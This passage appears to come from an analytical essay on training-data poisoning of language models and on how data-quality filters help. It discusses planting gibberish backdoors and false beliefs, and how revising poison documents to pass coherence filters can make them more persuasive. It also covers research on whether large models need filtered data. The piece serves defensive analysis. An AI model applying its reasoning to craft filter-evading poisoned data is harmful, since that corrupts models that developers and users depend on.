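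Evading a filter usually makes an attack harder or less effective. Gibberish is a very effective way to plant a gibberish backdoor, and a fluent substitute may need more documents or achieve less. But when the attacker wants to plant false beliefs, evading a coherence filter may strengthen the attack. Slocum and colleagues' planted documents became more persuasive when they were more consistent with one another, so revising documents to pass the filter could also make them more effective. The filter would mostly remove the incoherent documents that would have had the least effect.

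A plausibility filter might work better here, because the attacker can't make a claim more plausible without changing it. But the filter would work best against egregious falsehoods, which are already the hardest to plant, and least well against subtle ones.

### Do large models need filtered data?

The last objection is that filtering may make large models worse. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, then measured their loss on three collections of cleaner text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the unfiltered sample for enough passes.

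Adding junk text also did surprisingly little harm. The researchers mixed in web pages with their words in random order, and with enough training the 330-million-parameter model did better than it had without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original sample. They suggest that a model can still learn that France and Paris go together from a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris". This is further evidence that models can learn something useful from incoherent text.

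This doesn't mean that developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues experimented with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, and estimate from the results that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 700 times what it would take to train a trillion-parameter model on that text once (about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations).

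Their measure, the average loss on clean text, also can't detect poisoning. A backdoor from 250 documents would hardly affect it, and a model could improve on it while learning a few hundred falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false content that looks exactly like high-quality text. They didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but an attacker wouldn't need that much.

A developer could accept their argument about junk and still filter for poison, since the two aims conflict only for some kinds of document. A general quality filter also removes gibberish backdoors, so a developer who dropped the filter to gain more data would need another way to catch them.
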